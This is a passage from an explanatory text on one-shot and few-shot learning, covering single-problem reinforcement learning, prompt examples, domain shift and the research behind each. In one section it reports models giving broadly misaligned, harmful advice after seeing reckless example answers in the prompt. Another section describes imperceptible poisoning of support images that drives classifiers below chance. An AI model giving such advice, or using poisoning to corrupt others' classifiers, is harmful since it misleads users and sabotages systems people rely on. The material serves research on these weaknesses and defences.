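Within 100 steps, the model learned to give the reference answer almost every time, but its test scores kept rising after that. Its average across the six tests rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 when it trained on the sail problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 when it trained on the geometry problem.

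The entropy term helps explain this. It keeps the model trying different approaches, so an occasional attempt still fails and receives a large negative advantage. Without the term, test scores improved little after step 150. Wang and colleagues suggest that continued training on the solved problem discourages new approaches that lead to a wrong answer, but they have not tested this idea rigorously.

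The model overfit after about 1,400 steps on the sail problem. By step 1,860, its solutions to that problem mixed the correct calculation with meaningless text in several languages. Its solutions to test problems were still readable, and it scored 74.0% on MATH500.

### One problem, more than a million attempts

Wang and colleagues put 128 copies of the problem in each batch and had the model attempt each copy eight times. The program therefore graded 1,024 attempts per step and almost 1.6 million by step 1,540.

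"One example" therefore means one problem, but the model got feedback on many attempts at it. The single reference answer let a program grade every solution the model wrote, and those solutions could follow many different lines of reasoning. A model has much less to practise on with a labelled photograph of a bird, because there are only five names to choose from and no reasoning to vary. Using one maths problem saves the work of collecting others, but Wang and colleagues note that it doesn't reduce computation and may increase it.

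### Learning to finish an answer

The grading program looks for a final answer inside a box, which the model produces with a typesetting command. Before training, only 60% of the model's MATH500 responses contained a box. To measure how much the missing boxes mattered, Wang and colleagues trained the model on the sail problem again but rewarded any answer the program could read, right or wrong. This raised the MATH500 score to 65.4% and the six-test average to 29.2%. About four fifths of the gain on MATH500 and two thirds of the average gain therefore required no information about which answers were correct.

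Many of the correct answers missing from the box were missing from the rest of the response too. When a second language model checked whether each response contained the right answer anywhere, it found 35.8% correct before training and 74.6% at step 1,860, almost the same as the grading program. About 40% of the untrained model's responses ended in repetition, so many probably never reached an answer. Learning to finish its responses may account for much of the model's improvement.

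Training with only the entropy term and no reward raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points in 20 steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that this training also corrected the format, which may explain the gain. With further training of this kind, the model's output became random and its score fell to zero.

Putting the example in the prompt instead also helped. When given the sail problem and a solution it had written itself, the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised its average over six tests from 22.4% to 37.4%, compared with 40.2% after reinforcement learning. Prompting was a weaker substitute for reinforcement learning in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which reached 25.5% with the example in its prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that even an irrelevant prompt raised the larger model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over the usual prompt. The low starting scores are therefore a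 poor measure of what these models could already do.

Rewarding correct answers to the sail problem gave an average score 5.8 points higher than rewarding readable ones, so format does not explain all of the improvement. Wang and colleagues also trained the model on only the problem's last step, finding the cube root of 2,048. This step was the hardest for the model, but the average reached only 30.0%. The full problem may have helped more because it requires several steps of reasoning, which gives the model more ways to vary its approach.

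### Random rewards and remembered questions

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. The paper's first version also lists a gain of 26.0 points from training on one problem, less than five points more than from random rewards.

Random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction under GRPO, because GRPO limits how far a word's probability can move in one update, and this limit can be lopsided. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word with a probability of 0.85 and a limit of 20% in either direction. The upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit restricts the change. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely words even more likely, which helps if the model's existing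 tendencies are good.

Researchers disagree about which habits matter. Shao and colleagues point to the model's habit of reasoning in computer code without running it, which rose from 65% of responses to over 90% after training with false rewards. Wu and colleagues argue that the model was mainly recalling test questions from its pretraining. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 question, it completed 54.6% of the questions word for word. Meta's Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%.

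Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the pretraining data. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model's performance on these, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. This test is not decisive, because long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways, and reasoning in code may help less with them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also supports the memory explanation by identifying layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall.

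Results on Minerva Math, a set of university science and maths problems, are a better guide to the effect of training on one problem with correct rewards than either group's experiments with false rewards, which don't directly explain it. Given the first 60% of each Minerva question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of them, yet training on the sail problem raised its score from 11.0% to 27.9%. Word-for-word recall can hardly explain that gain, though format might explain much of it. For the smaller model, rewarding readable answers raised the Minerva score from 8.1% to 22.1%, and rewarding correct ones raised it to 29.8%. That difference of about eight points is the best evidence that the correct answer to one problem taught the model something of wider use.

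### A few different choices

That still leaves open whether the model gained new abilities or learned to use existing ones more reliably. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a four-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On 120 problems from an American school competition, the base model was right 10.0% of the time and the trained model 19.3%.

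They then had the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's next word, or part of a word, wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions, yet accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the full gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain. Forcing it to write "Wait" according to a fixed rule lowered accuracy to 4.5%, although the trained model used that word often. The gain seems to depend on choosing the right word at the right point in the solution.

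With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems at least once and the trained model solved 61.4%. Training had therefore made correct solutions more likely on the first try without increasing the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts. Zhang and colleagues trained on a large collection of problems, so their results apply only indirectly to training on one. But if the model already has useful methods and a few choices determine whether it uses them, that would help explain how practice on a sail problem could help with number theory.

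### One problem for several sciences

In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects outside mathematics. They had strong language models write problems combining several sciences, then chose one that needed a wide range of skills. The problem is to calculate how many photons of a given wavelength would supply enough energy to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA.

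Training Qwen2.5-7B on this problem raised its average score across eight subject areas from 6.4% to 30.8%. Training on the large MATH collection gave 19.5%, and on a selected subset of 1,389 problems, 25.0%. In maths, the single problem did about as well as the subset, at 38.3% against 38.0%, so its advantage over the subset came from other subjects. Each training step used 2,048 attempts.

This problem also seems to have a wrong reference answer. By the figures in the question, breaking the 30 bonds takes slightly more energy than two photons supply, so the minimum is three photons, but the reference answer is two. As with the sail problem, the training evidently did not depend on an accurate answer.

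The starting scores are another reason for caution. The untrained model scored 5.1% in biology and 3.3% in computer science, although many of the questions were multiple choice and random guessing should do better. The grading program probably failed to find an answer in many responses. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured this problem by comparing four seven-billion-parameter base models with versions trained on many maths problems. Under standard grading programs, the trained versions scored an average of 22.5 points higher on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. When Lyu graded the same responses with a program that also recognised answers outside a box, the gain was 4.0 points. One of the base models was Qwen2.5-7B, so a similar effect could account for much of Li and colleagues' improvement. However, Lyu found almost no such effect in a pair of models with 32 billion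 parameters.

### How far it holds in other models

Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with several models. The table gives average scores over the six maths tests, and the one-problem results come from training on the sail problem.

| Model | Before training | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
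| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6% | 37.1% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |

The two maths models that had not been trained to follow instructions scored almost as well after training on one problem as after training on all 1,209. The gap was larger for the general Qwen model and for the DeepSeek version, which had already learned from long worked solutions. With 16 problems, these two models came within about a point of their scores with the full set.

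Llama is the only model in the table from outside the Qwen family, and it improved by just 1.5 points. Its training was also unstable, with scores usually starting to fall before step 200. Shao and colleagues found that false rewards that helped Qwen models often produced no gain in Llama or OLMo models. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* notes that most papers questioning this kind of training used Qwen 2.5 models, which also show the largest gains.

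Training on 1,209 problems raised Llama's average by only 2.3 points, so its result with one problem doesn't mean that one was too few. The model seems to be limited more by what it had learned beforehand, or by how well this training method suits it. All these models are small by current standards, and Wang and colleagues did not test one-problem training on larger models or on other tasks with checkable answers, such as programming.

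## How the result depends on which example is given

Reinforcement learning on a single maths problem worked for most of the problems tried, probably because the model could make many graded attempts at each one. A single labelled photograph gives a classifier only one point in its embedding space, so the result depends much more on where that point lies.

### One misplaced example

In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the support photographs of species A and B lay at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the nearest-prototype rule labelled a query at (1, 1) as A. Suppose that label was right, and that each support photograph lies at the centre of its species' photographs.

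Now suppose the only photograph of A shows a wet juvenile, half hidden by leaves, and the network places it at (−4, 0). The squared distance from the query to A's example is 5² + 1² = 26, while the distance to B's is still 10. The rule therefore assigns the query to B, and a prototypical network's formula gives that wrong answer a probability of more than 99.9999%.

The classifier also gets other queries wrong. The boundary between the species lies halfway between their examples, so it has moved from 2 on the horizontal axis to 0, the centre of A's photographs. If those photographs are spread evenly around their centre, the classifier now assigns half of them to B. It makes fewer mistakes on B than before, because the boundary has moved away from B's photographs, so a test using only birds of species B would not reveal the problem.

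Four more photographs of A, all at (0, 0), would move A's average to (−0.8, 0). The query's squared distance to A would then be 1.8² + 1² = 4.24, and the rule would again classify the query as A. One such photograph would produce a tie, and two would be enough to restore the right answer.

### How much accuracy varies

Fu, Cao and Wu (2022), in *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition*, ran one method on 500 five-way one-shot tasks from miniImageNet. Its accuracy averaged 69.0%, but was 37.3% on the worst task and close to 100% on the best. They argue that researchers should report the worst case as well as the average.

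The 500 tasks differed in their classes as well as their photographs. *Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier* (2020) measures the two effects separately. Across 10,000 miniImageNet tasks with five photographs per class, accuracy ranged from 55.6% to 98%, and the choice of classes affected it much more than the choice of photographs. But averaging five photographs reduces the effect of an unusual one, so the choice of photograph probably matters more when there is only one per class.

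In *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021) kept the classes fixed and searched for the best and worst support photographs. Each class had 400 candidates and another 200 photographs as queries. To find the worst set, their program started with a random photograph of each class, tried all the candidates for the first class and kept the one that gave the lowest accuracy, then did the same for each remaining class. In one task, accuracy started at 73.5% and fell to 53.8% with the worst photograph of a snail, 37% after adding the worst photograph of a red pepper, and 2.9% after all five classes.

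The table gives results for a prototypical network on CIFAR-FS, averaged over several 5-way tasks.

| Examples per class | Worst photographs found | Random photographs | Best photographs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 63.8% | 84.9% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 80.1% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 27.3% | 83.0% | 91.4% |

Random guessing would score 20%. A classifier can score lower if, for example, species A's example lies among B's photographs and B's lies among A's, so that it confuses each species with the other. Such combinations must be very rare, because 400 candidates in each of five classes allow about ten trillion combinations. The snail photograph that lowered the score by 20 points is a better guide to ordinary bad luck, although it was still the worst of 400.

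The photographs that gave poor results had correct labels and mostly looked normal. In one task, only a mobile phone labelled "telephone" and a grey picture labelled "plain" seemed questionable. In a task where the worst photographs gave 2.9% accuracy, a linear classifier trained on all 400 candidates per class reached 94.3%, so the embedding wasn't the cause either.

Agarwal and colleagues tried to raise worst-case accuracy by using the worst photographs as support sets during training. For one method, it rose from 9.7% to 93.5% on the training classes but stayed at about 5% on new classes. The network had learned to pack the training classes into tight, well-separated clusters, but this did not carry over to classes it had never seen.

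Fu and colleagues addressed a different source of variation, the instability of adjusting a large network to a few photographs. They penalised the network for changing its embeddings of base-class images as it adapted. They also averaged the predictions of four versions of the network, each with the penalty applied to a different quarter of the base images. This improved both average and worst-case accuracy. But all four versions learn from the same support photographs, so averaging their predictions is unlikely to correct for a badly misplaced photograph.

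Labelling more photographs is the surest remedy. Someone who can label only one per class could, instead of picking at random, embed a batch of unlabelled photographs, see which ones form groups and label one near the middle of each group. If the network also handles text, the class name gives a second estimate of where the class lies. If that estimate is far from the one given by the photograph, that would be a reason to check the photograph.

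### What the example stands for

A typical example can still be ambiguous. If someone holds up a red wooden cube and calls it a "dax", the word could mean cubes, red things or wooden things. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean rabbits, animals, white things or that particular rabbit.

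People tend to extend a new word to objects of the same shape rather than the same colour, texture or size, which psychologists call the shape bias. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues tested one-shot classifiers for the same bias in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Each test had two labelled pictures, one matching the query picture in shape and the other in colour. When the query was a silver tuning fork, the labelled pictures were a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo.

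A nearest-neighbour rule on features from a network trained on ImageNet chose the shape match 68% of the time on pictures from psychology experiments and 97% of the time on pictures from the web. A matching network that took its input from the same network chose shape 70% and 100% of the time on the same two sets. Neither choice was right or wrong, since the labels fit either reading. The preference for shape came from the network's earlier training.

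The preference for shape also varied between networks that seemed interchangeable. Ritter and colleagues trained the same design 15 times from different random starting weights. All 15 networks had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but their preference for shape on the psychology pictures averaged 62.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. That set had only 50 tests, made from ten groups of objects on five backgrounds, so 4.9 points amounts to two or three tests. The variation may therefore come from a few tests in which the networks' choice was nearly tied. Matching networks inherited the preference of the network that supplied their input.

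A network that favours shape over colour could do badly at sorting fruit by ripeness, because ripeness often shows in the colour. A benchmark score wouldn't reveal this problem, but a few test pictures in which shape and colour point to different answers might. One of the researchers collected 90 such pictures from the web in about two days. A user could then choose a network whose preference suits the task.

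A second example can also help if it is different enough from the first. In the earlier case of birds with ten yes/no features, a second bird of the same species with identical features would rule out no more rules, while one that differed in three features would cut the remaining rules from 1,024 to 128. A typical photograph is best for locating the centre of a class, but the learner can infer more about the rule from a second photograph that looks as different as possible from the first. For systems that accept text, a written description can make clear which rule is correct without another example.

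### The label of the example in a prompt

Language models have a similar problem with examples in prompts. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) gave pairs of sentences to five open models, all small by current standards (roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters), and asked whether the first sentence implied the second. In the one-shot tests, the prompt contained one solved pair, and the researchers compared results across pairs with different labels.

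An example labelled "entailment", meaning that the first sentence implies the second, gave the best one-shot result in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The label seems to affect how often a model gives each answer. With no example, Llama 3.1 would have had to change 14% of its answers on one three-label dataset to match the true proportions of the labels. This fell to under 1% with an "entailment" example and rose to 30% with an example that had a different label. Mistral showed no significant effect on any dataset.

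One example could also be worse than none. On the same dataset, the small model Phi-4-mini gave almost every pair the same label when its prompt contained one example or five. With 15 examples it was right 80.7% of the time, about as often as the best model in the study. But Llama 3.1 did best with a single "entailment" example on all three datasets.

Including one example of each label is a sensible precaution, but it did not help Phi-4-mini. In several cases, such small sets did nearly as well as much larger ones. If the user has labelled test cases, the safest check is to compare several prompts on them.

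### The order of examples

When a one-shot test has several classes, the order of the examples also matters. One example each of five bird species can appear in a prompt in 120 orders. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes earlier findings that the order of examples sometimes affects accuracy more than which examples are chosen.

Recent models can still be very sensitive to order when they process many items in one prompt. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) tested this by changing only the order of the items. Accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst orders for every model, and by around 90 for Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick. It was usually highest when items with the most common label came first. These were items to process rather than solved examples, so the gaps may be smaller for ordinary one-shot prompts.

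A user can reduce the effect of example order without more labelled data. Five examples can be rotated to make five prompts, so that each example appears once in every position. Averaging the model's answers across these prompts cancels any general bias towards the first or last example, though this takes five runs instead of one.

### When correct examples lower accuracy

An example can be correct, clearly labelled and still unhelpful. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 film-review sentences as examples, each labelled positive or negative, and asked the models to label ordinary sentences. They then rewrote the examples, often by adding a negation, and corrected the labels to match. For instance, a sentence calling the film wonderful was changed so that the writer couldn't call it wonderful, and its label was changed from positive to negative.

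When all 32 examples were rewritten, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing examples with irrelevant facts, such as a statement about the sunrise, had only a mild effect. The task was evidently still clear, since every prompt stated it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a prompt full of negations leads a model to reverse the apparent meaning of ordinary sentences too.

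The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models were almost unaffected, so this seems to be mainly a weakness of small or older models. The order of the examples also mattered, but its effect varied by model. With 28 of the 32 examples rewritten, Llama-2-7B did worst when the four unchanged ones came first, far from the query, while Llama-3.1-8B did worst when they came last.

Ordinary examples don't always help a capable model. On hard logic problems, Gemma 4 31B was right 87.3% of the time without examples and 85.9% with eight, while Qwen 3.5 27B improved from 82.0% to 87.1%.

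Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, investigated why examples help some models and not others. He tested 12 open models on two tasks in Ukrainian, and ten gave usable answers. Examples raised accuracy by 24 percentage points on average when the models sorted news by topic, but by only 3.4 points when they predicted the outcomes of court cases. To fit the legal examples into the prompt, he had cut each to 300 characters, which may have removed much of what made them useful.

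Only Llama 3.3 70B did worse with examples on both tasks, by 2.5 points on news and 1.0 on court cases, and neither loss was statistically significant. When Ovcharov stopped the model from attending to the news examples, its accuracy rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, slightly above the 58.3% it had scored without examples. That is only seven more correct answers on 204 test items, so the evidence that the examples lowered its accuracy is weak.

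Ovcharov also measured how much the content of the examples changes a model's internal state. Adding examples makes the prompt much longer, which changes the state by itself, so he replaced the examples with random text of the same length and subtracted the change this caused. The models whose states changed most in response to the examples' content tended to benefit most from them. The correlation across the ten models was 0.65, but it fell to 0.50 when he left out one model. Examples may therefore fail mostly because their content has little effect on a model, rather than because it pushes the model towards wrong answers.

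It is worth checking how well the model does without an example before adding one to the prompt. If examples help, they should be correct and similar to the queries in style and difficulty.

### Narrow bad examples and broad misbehaviour

Training a language model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as insecure computer code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a version in which the harmful answers appear only in the prompt and the model's weights don't change.

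Each prompt contained eight answers that gave reckless advice, either about money or about extreme sports. In one condition, the answers appeared as examples of how an assistant had replied, and in the other, the same text appeared as excerpts from documents. The researchers then asked 64 other questions, many about topics such as philosophy or creative writing.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave clearly misaligned answers more often after receiving the financial or sports examples than after receiving the same text in documents. The difference was 30.0 percentage points for the financial examples and 31.6 points for the sports examples. With the documents, the model gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. In one case, when a user asked about isolation after moving abroad, the model that had received the reckless examples advised cutting off existing social support.

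The gap also depended on the choice of examples, ranging from 11 to 41 points across ten sets of eight financial examples. It was largest with two to eight examples, and it shrank with longer prompts because the model refused more often.

Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen 3.5 showed none, so this is a weakness of particular models rather than of in-context learning in general. Much like the red cube, a reckless answer about money is an ambiguous example. It fits both "be reckless about money" and "be reckless", and the susceptible models sometimes follow the broader rule.

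Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that similarity to the training data helps predict how far the bad behaviour spreads after fine-tuning. They compared how the model, before fine-tuning, internally represented the test questions and the harmful training data. The closer a question was to the training data, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. Rewriting the training data in a different format, such as turning medical advice into computer code, roughly halved the effect.

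This may not apply to prompts. When the same researchers prompted a model to act out an evil character, its behaviour did not depend on distance in this way.

When the example is text in a prompt, marking it as untrusted may prevent misaligned answers. Liu and colleagues added explicit requests to continue in the same style, which produced misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time. When they then used a system message, a higher-priority instruction from the developer, to mark the text as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in each of four tests was misaligned. They did not test attackers who adapt to the defence, so developers still need to screen examples before putting them in prompts.

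### Altered queries and altered examples

An attacker can exploit the model's dependence on its examples by altering images. Altering the support set (the labelled examples given to the model) is more serious than altering a query (an image to be classified), because it can affect every later answer.

In *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) changed support images too slightly for a person to notice. They mainly tested a relative of CNAPs, which adapts its features to each task. An attacker who knew the model's internal details could use these changes to push its accuracy below chance. The attack was highly effective even when only a fifth of the examples in each class were altered. They reported similar results for MAML and prototypical networks.

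The altered images were much less effective against other models. Even a similar system with a slightly different image network was considerably more resistant when the changes were hard to see and affected only half the examples. Oldewage and colleagues had expected images designed together to transfer to other models better than images altered one at a time, but they did not, even after several attempts to improve the transfer.

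This is only partly reassuring for one-shot systems, where a single altered image is a class's only example. Many users also rely on publicly available pretrained networks, whose details an attacker can study. An attacker who can choose the support photographs may not need to alter them, since Agarwal and colleagues found unaltered ones that reduced accuracy to about 5%.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on altered images. Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein adapted it to episodes in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (2019). In each episode, their program fits the model to an unaltered support set, alters the queries to cause as many errors as possible, and then adjusts the network to label the altered queries correctly.

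On five-shot miniImageNet tasks, the R2-D2 method scored 73.0% on ordinary queries and 0% on altered ones. Adversarial training protected it against some attacks, raising its score on altered queries to 31.5%, but lowered its ordinary accuracy by about 15 points, to 57.9%. Both scores were still higher than those from training a network on altered images in the usual way and then fitting it to the new task, which gave 39.1% on ordinary queries and 25.3% on altered ones.

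With one example per class, the trained version of R2-D2 scored 37.9% on ordinary queries and 20.6% on altered ones, barely above guessing. The training also targets altered queries, so these results provide little evidence about altered support images. Goldblum and colleagues tried altering both support and query images during training with MAML, but this slightly lowered accuracy on both ordinary and altered queries.

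Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021) try to detect altered support sets instead, in *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*. They noticed that altered images of a class tend to be unusually similar in the embedding, and expected that filtering would make them less so. Their program sets aside one support image as a test query and filters the others, for example by compressing and reconstructing them. If the classifier no longer labels the test image correctly using the filtered images, the program flags the set as suspicious. The method detected altered sets well on miniImageNet and bird photographs, and outperformed two simpler detectors.

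However, this method needs at least two examples per class, because one has to serve as the test. A user with a single photograph has to rely on controlling where it comes from, for instance by taking it themselves and storing it where nobody else can replace it.

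## What happens when the new task is unlike the training data

A one-shot learner makes up for missing examples with knowledge from earlier training on a particular kind of data. When a new task involves a different kind of data (domain shift), that knowledge may not apply. For example, a classifier trained on photographs can learn new features if it is then given thousands of labelled X-rays. With only one X-ray per diagnosis, it has to rely almost entirely on the features it learned from photographs.

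Karania and Maul's frozen network, which was about 93% accurate on birds with one photograph per species, did much worse on less familiar images. In the same kind of 5-way test, where guessing gives 20%, its accuracy was 62.1% on satellite images and 28.4% on skin lesions. Five examples per class raised accuracy on skin lesions only to 38.9%. Domain shift may not explain the whole gap, because types of skin lesion may look more alike than bird species.

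### Three parts of the error

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues adapt a formula from the theory of domain adaptation to separate the causes of error:

target error ≲ source error + ½ × distance between domains + residual error

The target error is the average error on new tasks, and the source error is the average error on tasks from the training domain. The distance measures how differently the network's embeddings are distributed in the two domains. The residual is the error that even the best single predictor for both domains would make.

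Suppose a network trained on birds has to classify X-rays. Its source error may be low, since it labels new birds well. The distance is large if the network places X-rays in a part of the embedding space where it never places bird photographs. The residual is large if no rule can separate the diagnoses using the network's features. A small distance is not enough by itself, because a network that gave every image the same embedding would have a distance of zero but be useless. Only the other terms would show that problem.

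The formula is only a guide for few-shot learning, where it has not been proved as a bound. The original theory covers one classifier with the same classes in both domains, but in few-shot learning the classes change and the program builds a new classifier from each support set. The residual is irreducible only while the network stays fixed, because retraining the network can give it better features.

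### Old classes from the same domain

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues tested matching, prototypical and relation networks on music notation, four collections of written characters or symbols, medical scans and two collections of photographs. The average gain was 33.41 points from pretraining on the same domain and 23.75 points from pretraining on another, but the gap varied widely between collections.

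Pretraining on the same domain added roughly 37 to 46 points for music notation and the four collections of writing, always more than pretraining on another domain did. For the two photograph collections, it added only 13.4 and 10.0 points, just 3.0 and 2.0 points more than pretraining on another domain did. The usual benchmark procedure therefore seems to overstate a system's performance most on specialised images.

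On Omniglot's handwritten characters, 5-way one-shot accuracy was 62.3% after pretraining on other Omniglot characters and averaged 43.4% after pretraining on the seven other collections. Both figures are far below published scores, which exceed 90% even with 20 candidates, probably because of the set-up. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues resized all images to 40 by 40 pixels, used the same settings for every collection and pretrained for only 4,000 episodes, while Santoro and colleagues had trained their memory network on 100,000. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues warn that their scores may not be comparable with other benchmarks. Comparisons between their own conditions are more informative because the set-up was the same each time, although longer training might change the size of the gaps.

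Pretraining on a different collection can occasionally work better. With 20 Omniglot characters and five examples of each, pretraining on Omniglot gave 61.7%, while the other collections gave between 45.5% and 72.6%. The best of them was probably another handwriting collection, since some of those have many more images than Omniglot.

### Pretraining without labels

Large image collections from other domains are easy to find, but many have no labels. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues trained on unlabelled images by treating each one as its own class. To build a 5-way episode, their program picks five images and makes altered copies of each by cropping, tilting, recolouring or blurring it slightly. The copies form the support set, the originals are the queries, and the network learns to match each original to its copies.

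One method of pretraining without real labels raised accuracy by 27.71 points over no pretraining, almost as much as the 27.97 points gained by pretraining with real labels. Both figures include some further training on the support set. A second method, which sorted the images into 1,000 groups by appearance and used the groups as classes, raised accuracy by 24.98 points.

The choice of alterations is also a form of prior knowledge, because it determines what the network learns to ignore. The researchers left out mirror images, since orientation can matter in medical scans, writing and music. They did include recolouring, which could hurt performance on a task such as sorting fruit by ripeness.

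A user may also have unlabelled images from the new domain. *Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty* (2022) compares pretraining on these with pretraining on labelled images from another domain. It recommends the labelled images when the two domains are similar and the new task is hard. Unlabelled images from the new domain are therefore probably most useful when no labelled images from a similar domain are available.

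### Choosing what to pretrain on

In Galan-Cuenca and colleagues' tests, the best pretraining collection for a given task beat the worst by an average of 11.2 points. Finding the best by trial would mean pretraining a network on every candidate, so they looked for measurements that could predict it in advance. These included the number of images per class, brightness, and how much a candidate collection overlaps with the new task's data in the embedding space of an existing network.

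No single measurement predicted the gains well, but a combination of them did. In half the cases, the collection chosen using this combination came within 1.37 points of the best one. The researchers seem to have picked the combination using the same eight collections they tested it on, so it may do less well on new ones. A much simpler rule, choosing a collection of the same general kind (writing for writing, photographs for photographs), came within 2.41 points of the best in half the cases. That is probably good enough for most users, if such a collection exists.

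### Crops, satellite images, skin lesions and X-rays

In 2020, Yunhui Guo and colleagues introduced a benchmark for this problem, with four kinds of image that are progressively less like ordinary photographs. *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026) describes them in order: pictures of diseased crops, which are natural photographs of a specialised subject; satellite images, which are in colour but lack perspective; close-up images of skin lesions; and chest X-rays, which have no perspective or colour and don't show natural scenes.

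*Dual Adaptive Representation Alignment for Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (2023) reports that few-shot methods of the time did not generalise well to these images. Plain transfer learning also tended to beat meta-learning on tasks from a different domain, which fits later results on other benchmarks.

*Reclaiming Lost Text Layers for Source-Free Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) gives more recent 5-way scores. The table compares a method that uses ResNet-18, a small image network, with two versions of CLIP, both adjusted to each support set. The improved version makes more use of the inner layers of CLIP's text network.

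| Images | ResNet-18, one example | CLIP, one example | Improved CLIP, one example | Improved CLIP, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop diseases | 79.7% | 84.2% | 87.0% | 97.2% |
| Satellite images | 69.7% | 81.7% | 85.0% | 94.6% |
| Skin lesions | 33.0% | 36.4% | 38.2% | 56.2% |
| Chest X-rays | 22.6% | 21.9% | 22.7% | 26.4% |

CLIP's much larger pretraining improved accuracy on satellite images by at least 12 points but made almost no difference on chest X-rays, where both systems were close to guessing. CLIP also had the advantage of receiving the class names. Other recent work has done little better on X-rays. *Reviving In-domain Fine-tuning Methods for Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (2026) reports 23.7% with one example, and *Addressing Exacerbated Attention Sink for Source-Free Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) reports 26.1% with five.

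These scores don't show how much of the problem is domain shift. Some tasks are hard for any few-shot learner even when the images are familiar, and diagnosing a chest X-ray from one example of each condition may be one of them. Whatever the cause, a high score on birds or crops is no evidence that the same system can read X-rays.

### Adjusting the prototypes to each query

One photograph is a poor guide to its class if the network emphasises the wrong features, so adjusting the class prototype for each new image might help. Karania and Maul's system passes the embeddings of the query and all the support images through a small transformer, which adjusts each embedding based on the others. The system then averages the adjusted support embeddings of each class to form its prototype, and picks the class whose prototype is nearest to the adjusted query. The transformer learned to make these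 adjustments on miniImageNet episodes, and no part of the system was updated for new domains.

On satellite images with one example per class, the adjustment corrected 6.2 errors per 100 queries but made 4.2 correct answers wrong, a net gain of about two points. With five examples per class, it corrected only 2.2 errors and made 2.9 correct answers wrong, so plain averages did better. The adjustment had fewer errors to correct with five examples because the error rate of plain averages had fallen from 37.9% to 17.2%. Most of the changed answers were close calls between two classes.

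On skin lesions, the domain where plain prototypes did worst, the adjustment slightly lowered one-shot accuracy in all five training runs.

Karania and Maul tried two extensions, but neither gave a reliable improvement. In the first, they processed up to five queries together, in case the extra unlabelled images revealed more about the new domain. In the second, they altered the brightness, colour and noise of the training images to imitate unfamiliar domains. This probably fails because skin lesions differ from ordinary photographs in much more than colour and lighting.

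### Noise and poor lighting

Poor image quality can also make a familiar subject look unlike the training data. Karania and Maul tested this by corrupting satellite images at five levels of severity, with five examples per class and the same kind of corruption in support images and queries. Under changes in brightness and contrast, plain prototypes mostly did as well as adjusted ones or better. Under noise alone, the two stayed within half a point of each other. Adjusting the prototypes helped only when all three kinds of corruption were severe, by 0.75 points at the fourth level and 1.02 at the fifth.

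In another test, only the support images were noisy and the queries were clean. At the highest noise level, the accuracy of plain prototypes on miniImageNet fell from about 98% to 55.7%, even though each prototype was an average of five images. The noise was heavy, but the result shows how much accuracy depends on the quality of the examples. With only one example, noise would probably lower accuracy further, because there are no others to average it with.

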